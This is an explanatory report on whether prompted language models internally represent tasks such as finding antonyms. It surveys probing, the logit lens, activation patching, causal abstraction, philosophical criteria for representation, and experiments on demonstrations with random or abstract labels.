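# Do prompted language models represent tasks, and what would show it?

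## Prompts, tasks and where in a model a task could be held

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. If the text is "hot: cold; big: small; clean:", the model will usually continue with "dirty". It will usually give the same answer to "Give the opposite of: clean". The only word the two prompts share is "clean", because the first gives two example pairs instead of asking for the opposite.

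Researchers call the worked pairs *demonstrations*, the description an *instruction*, and the final input (here "clean") the *query*. The *task* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the prompt specifies, in this case from a word to its antonym. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) begin with a similar pair of prompts. One lists Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris. The other is an instruction to map a country to its capital. Both end with Egypt as the query.

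We expect the same answer from both prompts, so we can ask whether the model's internal states also have something in common. A *task representation* would be a state that stands for "find the opposite" and stays much the same whether the query is "clean" or "tall". Davidson and colleagues use the term for information in the network that produces the right mapping from query to answer, as distinct from the answer itself. The distinction matters because a state that stood only for "dirty" would also appear under both prompts.

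Neither prompt changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developers fixed during training. Performing a task that only the prompt specifies, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. The bare text "clean:" is a *zero-shot prompt*, which has the query but no demonstrations. In many experiments on task representations it has no instruction either, though some authors also call an instruction without demonstrations zero-shot. A bare "clean:" gives the model little basis for predicting "dirty" rather than "tidy". Whatever the model has learned about the antonym of "clean" is in its weights and is equally available under all three prompts. Only the *activations*, the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a text, differ from prompt to prompt. So a representation of the task at hand, if there is one, must be somewhere in the activations.

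### Following the last token through the model

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments. Models differ in where they cut: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a teaching tool for looking inside models, mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The short words of the antonym prompt probably take one each, and the last token is the colon after "clean". The model turns every token into a long vector and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token position is that position's *residual stream*, and each layer updates it by addition:

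*new state = old state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feedforward network*

Before the first layer, the vector at the last colon encodes roughly that the token is a colon, and nothing about "clean" or opposites. The model must predict "dirty" from this position's final vector, so information about both the query and the task has to come from other positions through the *attention heads*, the only components that move information between positions.

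A head computes a query vector (unrelated to the query of a prompt) from the colon's current state, and a key and a value from every position up to and including the colon. It takes the dot product of the query vector with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to mix the values, applies one more fixed transformation, and adds the result to the colon's residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head that copies information from the adjectives to the position of "creature" makes "fly" or "huddle" more likely than "debate" as the next word. In the antonym prompt, one head might bring "clean" to the colon while another brings information from the two pairs.

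Attention heads can only read from earlier positions at the same depth. If the model computed at layer 10 how "cold" relates to "hot", heads at the colon could not read the result until layer 11. The feedforward network operates on one position at a time, where it combines what the heads have delivered and adds related information from its weights.

After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts the colon's final state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token that scores 2 higher than another is therefore about 7.4 times as probable. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

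A task could be held in several places along this route. It could be in the colon's residual stream at some middle layer, in the outputs of a few heads that write to it, or spread across the tokens of the demonstrations, with the heads gathering the pieces again whenever the model needs them. For longer outputs, the model's architecture gives a reason to take the last option seriously. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that passing a state to a later token always uses up a layer, so a state that forms in a late layer can be passed on only a few times. They propose that a model writing code keeps re-deriving its current sub-goal from the task description instead of carrying it from token to token.

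The instruction prompt slightly complicates the comparison because its last token is "clean" itself. Experimenters usually add an answer marker, such as the "A:" in Davidson and colleagues' prompts, so that both kinds of prompt end the same way.

### Reading, translating and patching activations

Three operations on activations recur throughout this research. All of them require access to the inside of the model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) of up to about 72 billion parameters. Companies can also perform these operations on their own models. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the "opposite of small" in several languages and found that the same internal features for smallness and for oppositeness became active. This is some evidence that Claude represents the antonym task, but each prompt was an instruction, so it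 is not evidence about prompts that use demonstrations.

The simplest operation is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Here, that property is which task the prompt asks for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes logistic regression as a common choice of probe. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) uses an even simpler version with eight tasks, including an antonym task. It averages the activations for each task at a given layer and position, then assigns each new activation to the task with the nearest average. With equal numbers of prompts per task, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so accuracy far above that means that information about the task is present at that layer and position.

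Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. The probe may also detect some other property that varies with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems, and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Accuracy fell to chance once they had statistically removed the source of the problem, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the source also removed the label and made the fall almost inevitable. A design like this cannot separate reasoning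 from format. An antonym probe would run the same risk if the antonym prompts used colons and the translation prompts used arrows.

Low probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models learned two copying tasks, and a probe could clearly tell the tasks apart only in the later layers of models whose training had favoured one of them. The paper's explanation is that the two tasks share entangled circuitry in the other models.

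Translating a model's internal states into vocabulary words needs no training. The unembedding step normally runs once, on the final state, but a researcher can also apply it to a middle layer's state and list the words closest to that state. This is called the *logit lens*. It also works on the output of a single attention head, because the layers only add to the residual stream. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the prompt "The antonym of push is". The outputs of two heads decoded to "opposite", along with words for "opposite" or "reverse" in other languages. The answer, "pull", was not among the top words listed in the paper.

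"Opposite" may just echo "antonym", which the prompt contains. Their plurals example is stronger evidence, because the prompt "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" names no task, yet one head's output still decoded to "multiple". Lincroft and colleagues caution that the lens can miss information the model depends on, since that information may never appear as a top-ranked word, and that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

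*Activation patching* changes the computation itself by overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, to see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the saved activation comes from layer 20 at the token "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for this activation. When they copied it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation was therefore enough to produce "Paris" in that setting, which the logit lens ranking alone could not have shown.

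That patch moved information about a place, while the task stayed the same. To test for a task representation, researchers instead save activations from prompts that specify the antonym task, write them into the bare prompt "clean:", and check whether "dirty" becomes more probable. The saved activations should come from prompts with other queries, or from an average over many prompts, because otherwise they may carry the answer as well as the task. One successful patch is weak evidence, so researchers normally repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing an activation with zeros or noise can push the model outside its normal range, and that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which makes the patched component's role hard to judge.

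### How a model could manage without a task representation

Even if no state in the model stands for the task, the demonstrations still help a good deal. An adjective has followed every earlier colon, so the model can favour adjectives. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. At the last colon, they would raise the probability of "cold" and "small", which are wrong but are the right kind of word. "Clean" resembles "hot" and "big", each of which appeared with the word that usually accompanies it, and in ordinary text "dirty" usually accompanies "clean". Together these tendencies might make "dirty" the most likely answer without anything that stands for oppositeness. The instruction prompt has no earlier answers to imitate, but the training text surely contains many sentences in which "opposite", "clean" and "dirty"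 occur together.

This is a local version of a broader view, which Beckmann and Queloz call deflationary, that language models are in effect enormous tables of how often words follow one another. They reject it as a general picture, largely because of what researchers have found inside models. But they accept that models memorise passages, track word statistics and exploit shallow correlations, alongside more structured mechanisms. They think we should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task.

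That seems right for antonyms, where association and a task representation could easily both contribute to the answer. Association certainly does in some cases. Yang and colleagues report that when the task was to name a product's maker, the model sometimes responded to "Bluesmobile" with *The Blues Brothers*, the film the car appears in, instead of "Dodge".

### Why the answer matters

The two accounts predict different results on new inputs. If a state for oppositeness drives the output, the model should do about as well on "convex" or "verbose" as its knowledge of those words permits. If the model relies on resemblance to earlier items, its accuracy should drop as the query becomes less similar to everyday adjectives like "hot" and "big". The difference matters to anyone who has tested a model on fifty words and wants to rely on it for new ones.

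Language models are also sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's antonym accuracy on the same set of words could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt's style, its phrasing and the number of demonstrations. If the model represents the task, this could be because some prompts activate the representation only weakly. In their data, the heads whose outputs decode to task words responded more strongly to prompts that led to correct answers, and artificially strengthening those heads corrected some, but not all, of the failures.

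The third reason is monitoring. If a task representation exists and people can read it, they could check which task a model is carrying out before it finishes its output. Sen Sharma and colleagues partly achieved this with the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They summed the outputs of 122 attention heads at a point just before the model began a new step of a program, then inserted the sum into a second run of the same model, whose prompt asked which operation was under way. The model's answer matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time when the sum came from the end of the preceding line, and more than 90% of the time when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the code for the step began. These figures are somewhat high because the language model that scored the answers also gave credit for partial matches. Inserting the same vector into the model's run on a C++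 program triggered the same operation there, with a mean success rate of about 87%. The method could also describe the unstated rule behind a prompt made of demonstrations.

A monitor of this kind would work only if the representation looked the same however the user phrased the request. Davidson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. In the Llama models they studied, which had 3 and 8 billion parameters, demonstrations and instructions relied mostly on different attention heads. A monitor tuned on "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" might therefore miss the same task in "Give the opposite of: clean".

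## What would count as representing a task

In machine learning, "representation" often just means the activations somewhere between a model's input and its output. In that sense every language model represents every task, because a prompt for antonyms produces different activations from a prompt for translations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the word has become vacuous when people use it this way.

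A state can also carry information about something without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system to read them. The claim that a model represents the antonym task should therefore mean more than that its activations vary with the task. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about how much more it should mean, and the answer determines which experiments are relevant to the claim.

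### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many of these philosophers accept and worked out how to test them in language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- it carries information about the property (*information*);
- the system uses this information to perform its task (*use*);
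- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input (*misrepresentation*).

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. Her examples are mostly grammatical, such as whether a model treats "waltzes" as a noun or a verb. In this report, the property is the task the prompt specifies.

That choice affects the design of the experiment. If all the prompts ask for antonyms, the property never varies, and no activation can carry information about it. Harding measures information as

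*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

where Z is the property, h is the activation, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The result is the number of bits by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. With antonym prompts alone, H(Z) is zero. With eight equally common tasks it is 3 bits. A probe then gives a lower bound on the information. Its expected loss on new prompts cannot be smaller than H(Z | h), so a loss of 0.5 bits means that the activations carry at least 2.5 bits about the task. A poor probe shows little, because a better one might exist.

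The information condition is easy to meet. The prompt already contains any information about the task that later activations could carry, since processing cannot add information.

To test for use, a researcher alters an activation so that it carries less information about the task, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and sees whether the answers get worse. It is hard to confirm that the task information has been reduced, because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the alteration to make every plausible probe's prediction of the task less certain. A plausible probe is, roughly, one that is linear and no bigger than necessary. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because one vector carries many kinds of information. The state at the final colon may hold the query "clean" and the answer's expected part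 of speech, an adjective, along with the task. If the alteration also erases "clean", the answers will get worse whether or not the model was using the task information. Researchers can check for this by testing whether other probes can still decode the query and the expected part of speech from the altered state.

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose a model continues "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" with "spotless". Its state at the last colon may have misrepresented the task as giving synonyms, and the later layers correctly supplied one. Or the state may have correctly represented the task as giving antonyms, and the model retrieved the wrong word.

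Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this condition into a patching test. They would take activations that carry information about a property, patch them into a run on an input that lacks the property, and check whether the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the input as having it. For antonyms, one could start with a prompt for the French translation of "clean" ("propre") and patch in the state from a set of antonym prompts. If the model now answers "dirty", it is treating a translation prompt as an antonym prompt, which means the state can misrepresent the prompt's task.

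On Yetman's account, which leaves out misrepresentation, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Full accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

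This is a good argument against inferring a wrong state from a wrong answer. But it does not show that a state could represent the antonym task while being unable to get the task wrong. Anyone who wants to repair a model's errors also needs to know which of them begin in the state. Yetman's map example suggests a further requirement. A map of Toronto helps with any journey across the city, and a state for the antonym task should similarly help the model find opposites for "clean", "tall" and "convex", and do so for more than one wording of the request.

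A task state also differs from a map, whose role is only to fit the world. Yetman's account covers states with that role and sets aside those, like desires, whose role is to change the world to fit them. A task state seems to have both roles, since it records the task specified in the prompt and guides the later layers in performing it.

An account of task representation must also explain what makes such a state *wrong*. On many theories, a state is wrong relative to a function that the system acquired through selection or learning. Developers train language models primarily to predict text, and Harding leaves open whether in-context learning can give a model a function of its own. She avoids this question by stipulating the task. That causes no problem when the prompt states the task, as in "Give the opposite of: clean", but when the prompt gives only two example pairs, someone has to decide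 which task they illustrate.

### Usable and used

An accurate probe and a successful removal experiment support different claims. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable by later stages, and the system actually uses it.

A state can have some of these properties without the others. The retina's output is useful because it contains the information needed to identify an object, but extracting that information takes much more processing. A rat in a maze may have an easily readable record of the walls' texture that doesn't help it find food. A state can also be both useful and easy to read but have no effect on anything the system does. A linear probe that reads "antonym" from the state at the final colon therefore shows only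 that the state is usable.

Evidence that a model uses an internal state leaves open what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that activity in a frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, drives it to snap at prey, but they still debate what that activity represents. The same problem could arise with a language model. Suppose that removing some state stops the model from producing antonyms. The state might represent oppositeness, or only "answer with a single adjective", and we couldn't tell which from the removal alone.

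Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions, because different projects need different ones. To explain why the model answered "dirty", we need a state that it used. A monitor could perhaps rely on a usable state, since it only has to read the task correctly. But if that state has no influence on the model's behaviour, the behaviour could change while the state stayed the same.

### What "explicit" can mean

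Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model represents a task explicitly. One thing they may mean is that the task is separable from other content, so that one could change "antonym" to "translation" in the model's state without changing the query word, "clean". If the model had one state for the opposite of "clean" and an unrelated one for the opposite of "tall", information about the task would be present but not separable from the query. Machine-learning researchers call separable content *disentangled*, though Baker and colleagues point out that the term has several meanings.

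In neuroscience, information is usually called "explicit" if a single plausible step of further processing can extract it, which in practice tends to mean that a linear decoder can. Whether a state is explicit in this sense depends on what is reading it, just as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. The linear standard has some justification for language models, because attention heads begin by applying linear transformations to the (normalised) residual stream.

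"Explicit" can also mean available to many later processes. A task state that only one attention head can read is less available than one that influences word choice, answer format and when the model stops.

Finally, people call knowledge explicit when whoever has it can put it into words, as when a model describes the pattern in the prompt as "opposites". Yetman does not require this. The standard examples of representations in cognitive science, such as cognitive maps and parse trees, are not open to introspection. A model's ability to report the rule is also weak evidence about the state that produced "dirty", because the model could produce its description by processing the demonstrations again.

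### Tacit knowledge and the common cause

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour that a rule *guides*. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. For a rule to guide behaviour, Quine required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Most English speakers speak in ways that fit the rules of English grammar, but cannot state those rules. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that the rules guide speakers anyway, unconsciously. Quine objected that two different sets of rules can generate the same sentences, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides speakers.

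The same difficulty arises for a model that gets every antonym right. Its answers fit the rule "give the opposite", but they also fit a long list of separate pairs. Yetman calls such a list a look-up table and notes that a strict one cannot cover new inputs, just as a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12. A looser table could return the answer for the most similar entry. Yetman's example is an English-French translator that has no entry for "kitty" but gives "chaton" because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". As Yetman points out, this system still represents features of its input, but those features are spellings. A model that responded to the input "clean" based on the word's resemblance to "hot" and "big" would also represent something, though not necessarily oppositeness.

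Gareth Evans gave an influential answer to Quine's problem in 1981. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has twenty entries, one for each name and predicate, plus a rule for combining them. The two theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if a single state causes the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. Such a speaker would tend to acquire or lose understanding of those ten sentences together. Martin Davies developed this into a requirement of *causal systematicity*, under which input-output pairs that share a pattern must also share a cause.

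Ten tasks and ten words can be combined into a hundred prompts, such as the opposite of "clean", the French for "clean" and the opposite of "tall". A model could handle each combination separately, or it could combine an internal state for the task with another for the word. If it combines states, damaging the antonym state should stop the model from giving the opposites of all ten words but leave it able to translate them into French. The translations are a control, because damage to something more general, such as the processing of colons, would impair every task.

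With antonyms, the common cause can explain only part of each answer. No rule computes "dirty" from "clean", so the model must have learned that pair. The ten antonym prompts could share only whatever selects the opposite from the many words the model associates with the query. Failure on an obscure word is therefore evidence against a task representation only if the model can produce the word's antonym under some other prompt.

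Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Davies requires, roughly, that we can describe the system's inputs and outputs by their meaning, that the internal states for inputs with something in common share a property that affects processing (he calls this syntactic structure), and that the processing is causally systematic. He concluded that neural networks do not meet these constraints, but Budding replies that certain architectural features of current language models do.

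Her subject is semantic knowledge, as when people say that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France. That knowledge is in the weights, not the activations, so her conclusion does not automatically extend to task states. But the three constraints apply equally well to task states, and a model could meet them all without being able to describe what it is doing. A tacit state can still be explicit in the neuroscientist's sense, since a linear probe might read it easily.

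### Matching a network to an algorithm

Evans's proposal needs a precise account of what makes one state in a network the common cause. *Causal abstraction* provides one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They write the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables each computed from earlier ones, and map parts of the network onto the variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing any of those parts has the same effect, under this mapping, as making the matching change to its variable in the causal model.

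Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂ is 1 if the second does. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a small network they built by hand, two hidden units correspond to B₁. One holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it does not, and the other holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero if it does not. The two units are equal (both zero) exactly when the inputs are equal, so we can read B₁ from whether the units agree.

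To test the match, a researcher copies these two units from a run in which the first pair differs into a run in which both pairs match. The output should change from "yes" to "no". In a network that had learned the task through training, no group of neurons corresponded to the variables, but researchers found the variables after rotating the activation space.

The corresponding algorithm for antonyms needs a variable T for the task, a variable Q for the query, and an answer that depends on both. In an antonym prompt with the query "clean", replacing T with its value from a French translation prompt should change the answer from "dirty" to "propre". Replacing Q instead with its value from a prompt about "tall" should change the answer to "short". The *interchange-intervention accuracy* of the proposed match is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

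Harding's conditions also apply here. Geiger and colleagues point out that B₂ carries information about whether the second pair matches, that the output depends on B₂, and that B₂ can be wrong, for example when someone sets it to 0 although both faces in the pair are smiling. The same is true of T in an algorithm for antonyms, and any part of the network that matches T would inherit its content.

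Real networks match simple algorithms only imperfectly, which makes errors hard to define. Suppose a model gives the right antonym for every word except "clean", for which it gives "tidy". The algorithm "give the antonym, except that 'clean' goes to 'tidy'" matches this model better than "give the antonym" does, and by that algorithm the model has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that matches the network less accurately. One reason may be that simpler algorithms are more useful for prediction. Another is that a larger system around the network may treat "tidy" as an error and act to correct it.

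### Can any network match any algorithm?

The definition so far does not limit how complicated the mapping from network to algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the value of any variable from them. In effect, the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the mapping does.

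Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They matched untrained, randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the indirect object task (completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"), with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Someone could presumably use the same method to "find" an antonym variable in a model that was never trained on English.

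Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear mappings, but they object that this restriction assumes networks encode information linearly, which may be false. There is evidence of non-linear encoding, including in small recurrent networks, but in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

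In a more general reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets one control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that all such mappings are explanatory. Researchers observe a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict what it will do in other cases, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces really uses the two-pair algorithm, the same algorithm should also work for arrows pointing up and down.

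I think this is the better standard for a claim about tasks. To apply it, researchers should fit the mapping on some words and layouts, test it on others, and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the score comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned. This objection is much weaker against experiments that average the activations from many antonym prompts and write the average into another run, because they don't use a fitted mapping.

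### Can a few examples pick out one task?

Another objection is that the demonstrations in a prompt always fit more than one task. The pairs "hot: cold; big: small" fit the task of giving the opposite. They also fit the task of naming the adjective that people most often join to the query with "and", which for "clean" might give "tidy". A third task that fits is giving the opposite of words with up to five letters and a synonym of longer ones. Further demonstrations would exclude some of these tasks, but any finite set of demonstrations or test questions fits indefinitely many. It can therefore look arbitrary to say that the model represents one of these tasks and not another.

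Researchers can easily distinguish many of the rival descriptions by trying a word for which they give different answers. "Clean" separates opposites from common partners, and "expensive" separates opposites from the rule about word length. As Evans pointed out, the causes may still differ even when two descriptions agree on every word tested. A model that switched to synonyms for longer words would need a component sensitive to length, and researchers could look for it.

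That still leaves rules that differ only on untested inputs. Every generalisation from a finite sample has this problem, so it is sensible to limit the claim. Geiger and colleagues say that if the child failed with arrows, the variable would represent sameness at most within some limited domain. By the same reasoning, tests on everyday adjectives support a claim only about everyday adjectives. To go further, we have to prefer simple rules to contrived ones. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to generalise in ways that amount to compressing their data. This makes "opposite" more likely than a rule with an arbitrary exception, but doesn't prove it. The task is also slightly vague, since "dirty", "unclean" and "soiled" are all defensible opposites of "clean".

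### Six separate claims

Someone who says that a model represents the antonym task may be making any of the six claims in the table. Evidence for one claim can leave another open. For example, a researcher may be able to make a model produce antonyms by writing a state into a bare prompt, even though the model normally produces them in another way. A model may also rely on a separate state for each format. The results in the last column count against a claim only if the experiment could have detected the effect. A linear probe, for instance, can miss information that is encoded non-linearly.

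| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour fits the task. | It gives opposites for new words, including words for which rival tasks have different answers. | It fails on words whose opposites it can give under another prompt, or its answers follow a rival task. |
| The task can be read from activations. | A simple probe identifies the task for new words and new layouts. | The probe falls to chance when prompts for different tasks share the same layout and type of answer. |
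| A compact state is enough to bring the task about. | Writing in a state from prompts with other queries makes the model continue "clean:" with "dirty", and works for other new words. | The state does no better than one from an unrelated task, or helps only with words from the prompts that supplied it. |
| The model ordinarily relies on that state. | Removing the state from normal antonym prompts spoils the answers, while the same removal leaves translations of the same words intact. | Antonyms survive the removal, or every task suffers equally. |
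| The state is the same across formats. | States from demonstrations and from instructions can replace each other, and removing what they share spoils both kinds of prompt. | Each format depends on a different state, and removing one leaves the other format unharmed. |
| A wrong state explains a wrong answer. | When the model answers "spotless", its state resembles the one for synonyms, and replacing it with the antonym state produces "dirty". | The antonym state is already present when the model errs, or replacing the state does not correct the answer. |

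## Changing the prompt and watching the answers

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test whether its behaviour fits a task, without access to its weights, by changing one part of the prompt at a time and checking which changes affect the answers. If "hot: small; big: cold; clean:" produces "dirty" as often as the correctly paired prompt does, the answer doesn't depend on each example word being paired with its opposite.

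Most of these experiments use classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of *labels*, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguished four things that demonstrations supply: the pairing of inputs with labels, the set of possible labels, the kind of text used as input, and the layout in which inputs and labels alternate. The table changes each of these in one small prompt and adds variants from other experiments. The query is "superb cast:" in every row but the last.

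| Variant | Demonstrations | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | superb acting: positive; dull plot: negative; moving story: positive; badly written: negative | Nothing |
| Random labels | superb acting: negative; dull plot: negative; moving story: positive; badly written: positive | The pairing |
| Flipped labels | superb acting: negative; dull plot: positive; moving story: negative; badly written: positive | The pairing, which is now consistently reversed |
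| Random English words | superb acting: wave; dull plot: wave; moving story: lamp; badly written: lamp | The label set and the pairing |
| Arbitrary labels | superb acting: foo; dull plot: bar; moving story: foo; badly written: bar | The label set only |
| Identical labels | superb acting: negative; dull plot: negative; moving story: negative; badly written: negative | The pairing and the variety of labels |
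| Unrelated inputs | open until six: negative; two cups of flour: negative; printed in colour: positive; mind the step: positive | The kind of input and the pairing |
| Inputs only | superb acting; dull plot; moving story; badly written | The layout, with no labels |
| Labels only | positive; negative; positive; negative | The layout, with no inputs |
| Word cipher | Tuesday acting: positive; ladder plot: negative; moving story: positive; badly written: negative; query "Tuesday cast:" | Some input words, each with a fixed substitute |

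Several variants change two things at once, so true labels are not always the right baseline. For example, comparing random English words with random labels measures the effect of the label set, because neither variant pairs inputs with labels in a meaningful way.

### What random labels cost

Min and colleagues tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In the two models they examined most closely, even demonstrations with entirely wrong labels worked better than no demonstrations.

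Other changes lowered performance more. Taking the inputs from an unrelated collection of news text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points more than random labels did when the model had to produce the label, which Min and colleagues call the *direct* method. In their *channel* method, the researcher places each candidate label before the query and compares how probable each label makes the query's text. The difference there was at most 2 points, probably because the model never has to produce a label. Prompts without the alternating layout did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse.

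Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned in training how to map inputs to labels, and that the demonstrations mainly showed them what kinds of input, label and layout to expect. Their averages support this, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-J losing nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Some of the other models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with true labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

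In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the test with more demonstrations and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. When a model did better than guessing with true labels, switching to random labels almost always made it significantly worse. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, the average log-likelihood of the right label fell by 0.51, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower. Accuracy can miss a loss of this size, because a model still answers "positive" if the probability of that label falls from 0.95 to 0.57.

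Random labels can also lower accuracy substantially in newer models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight demonstrations of sorting descriptions into dog, cat, bird or fish. Random labels lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 78% to 73% and Qwen3-8B's from about 90% to 45%. These models differ in more than size, but Kossen and colleagues also found that larger models generally reacted more to random labels. The small drop that Min and colleagues measured therefore seems to reflect their models and measurements rather than a general property of in-context learning.

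Later evidence better supports the importance of the label set. Liu also labelled animal descriptions with nonsense words from a set of five, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog", even when the query described a dog. When all the demonstrations had the same wrong label, accuracy was at most 12% in all six models tested. That result is harder to interpret because eight demonstrations labelled "cat" fit the rule "always answer 'cat'".

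The correct answer to the antonym prompt "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" is "dirty", which doesn't appear in the prompt. A model that only chose among the outputs it had been shown would therefore get it wrong.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A model could use demonstrations in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call task recognition and task learning. *Task recognition* means identifying an already known task from the demonstrations and then applying what the model learned about it in training. *Task learning* means picking up a new input-output mapping from the pairs. If a model relies on recognition alone, then by their definition

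*P(answer | query, pairs) = P(answer | query, inputs, labels)*

In other words, the model would give the same answer however the researcher matched the inputs with the labels.

Pan and colleagues compared true, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets. The abstract labels were digits, letters or symbols, used consistently within each prompt. Random labels were meant to let a model only recognise the task, while abstract labels were meant to make it learn the task from the examples. Because "0" turned out to be associated with "negative", they reassigned the abstract labels to classes for every prompt.

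With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Given eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat guessing by about 10 points. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations helped large models considerably but small ones only a little. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open-weight model, matched their true-label accuracy with just 16 demonstrations. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

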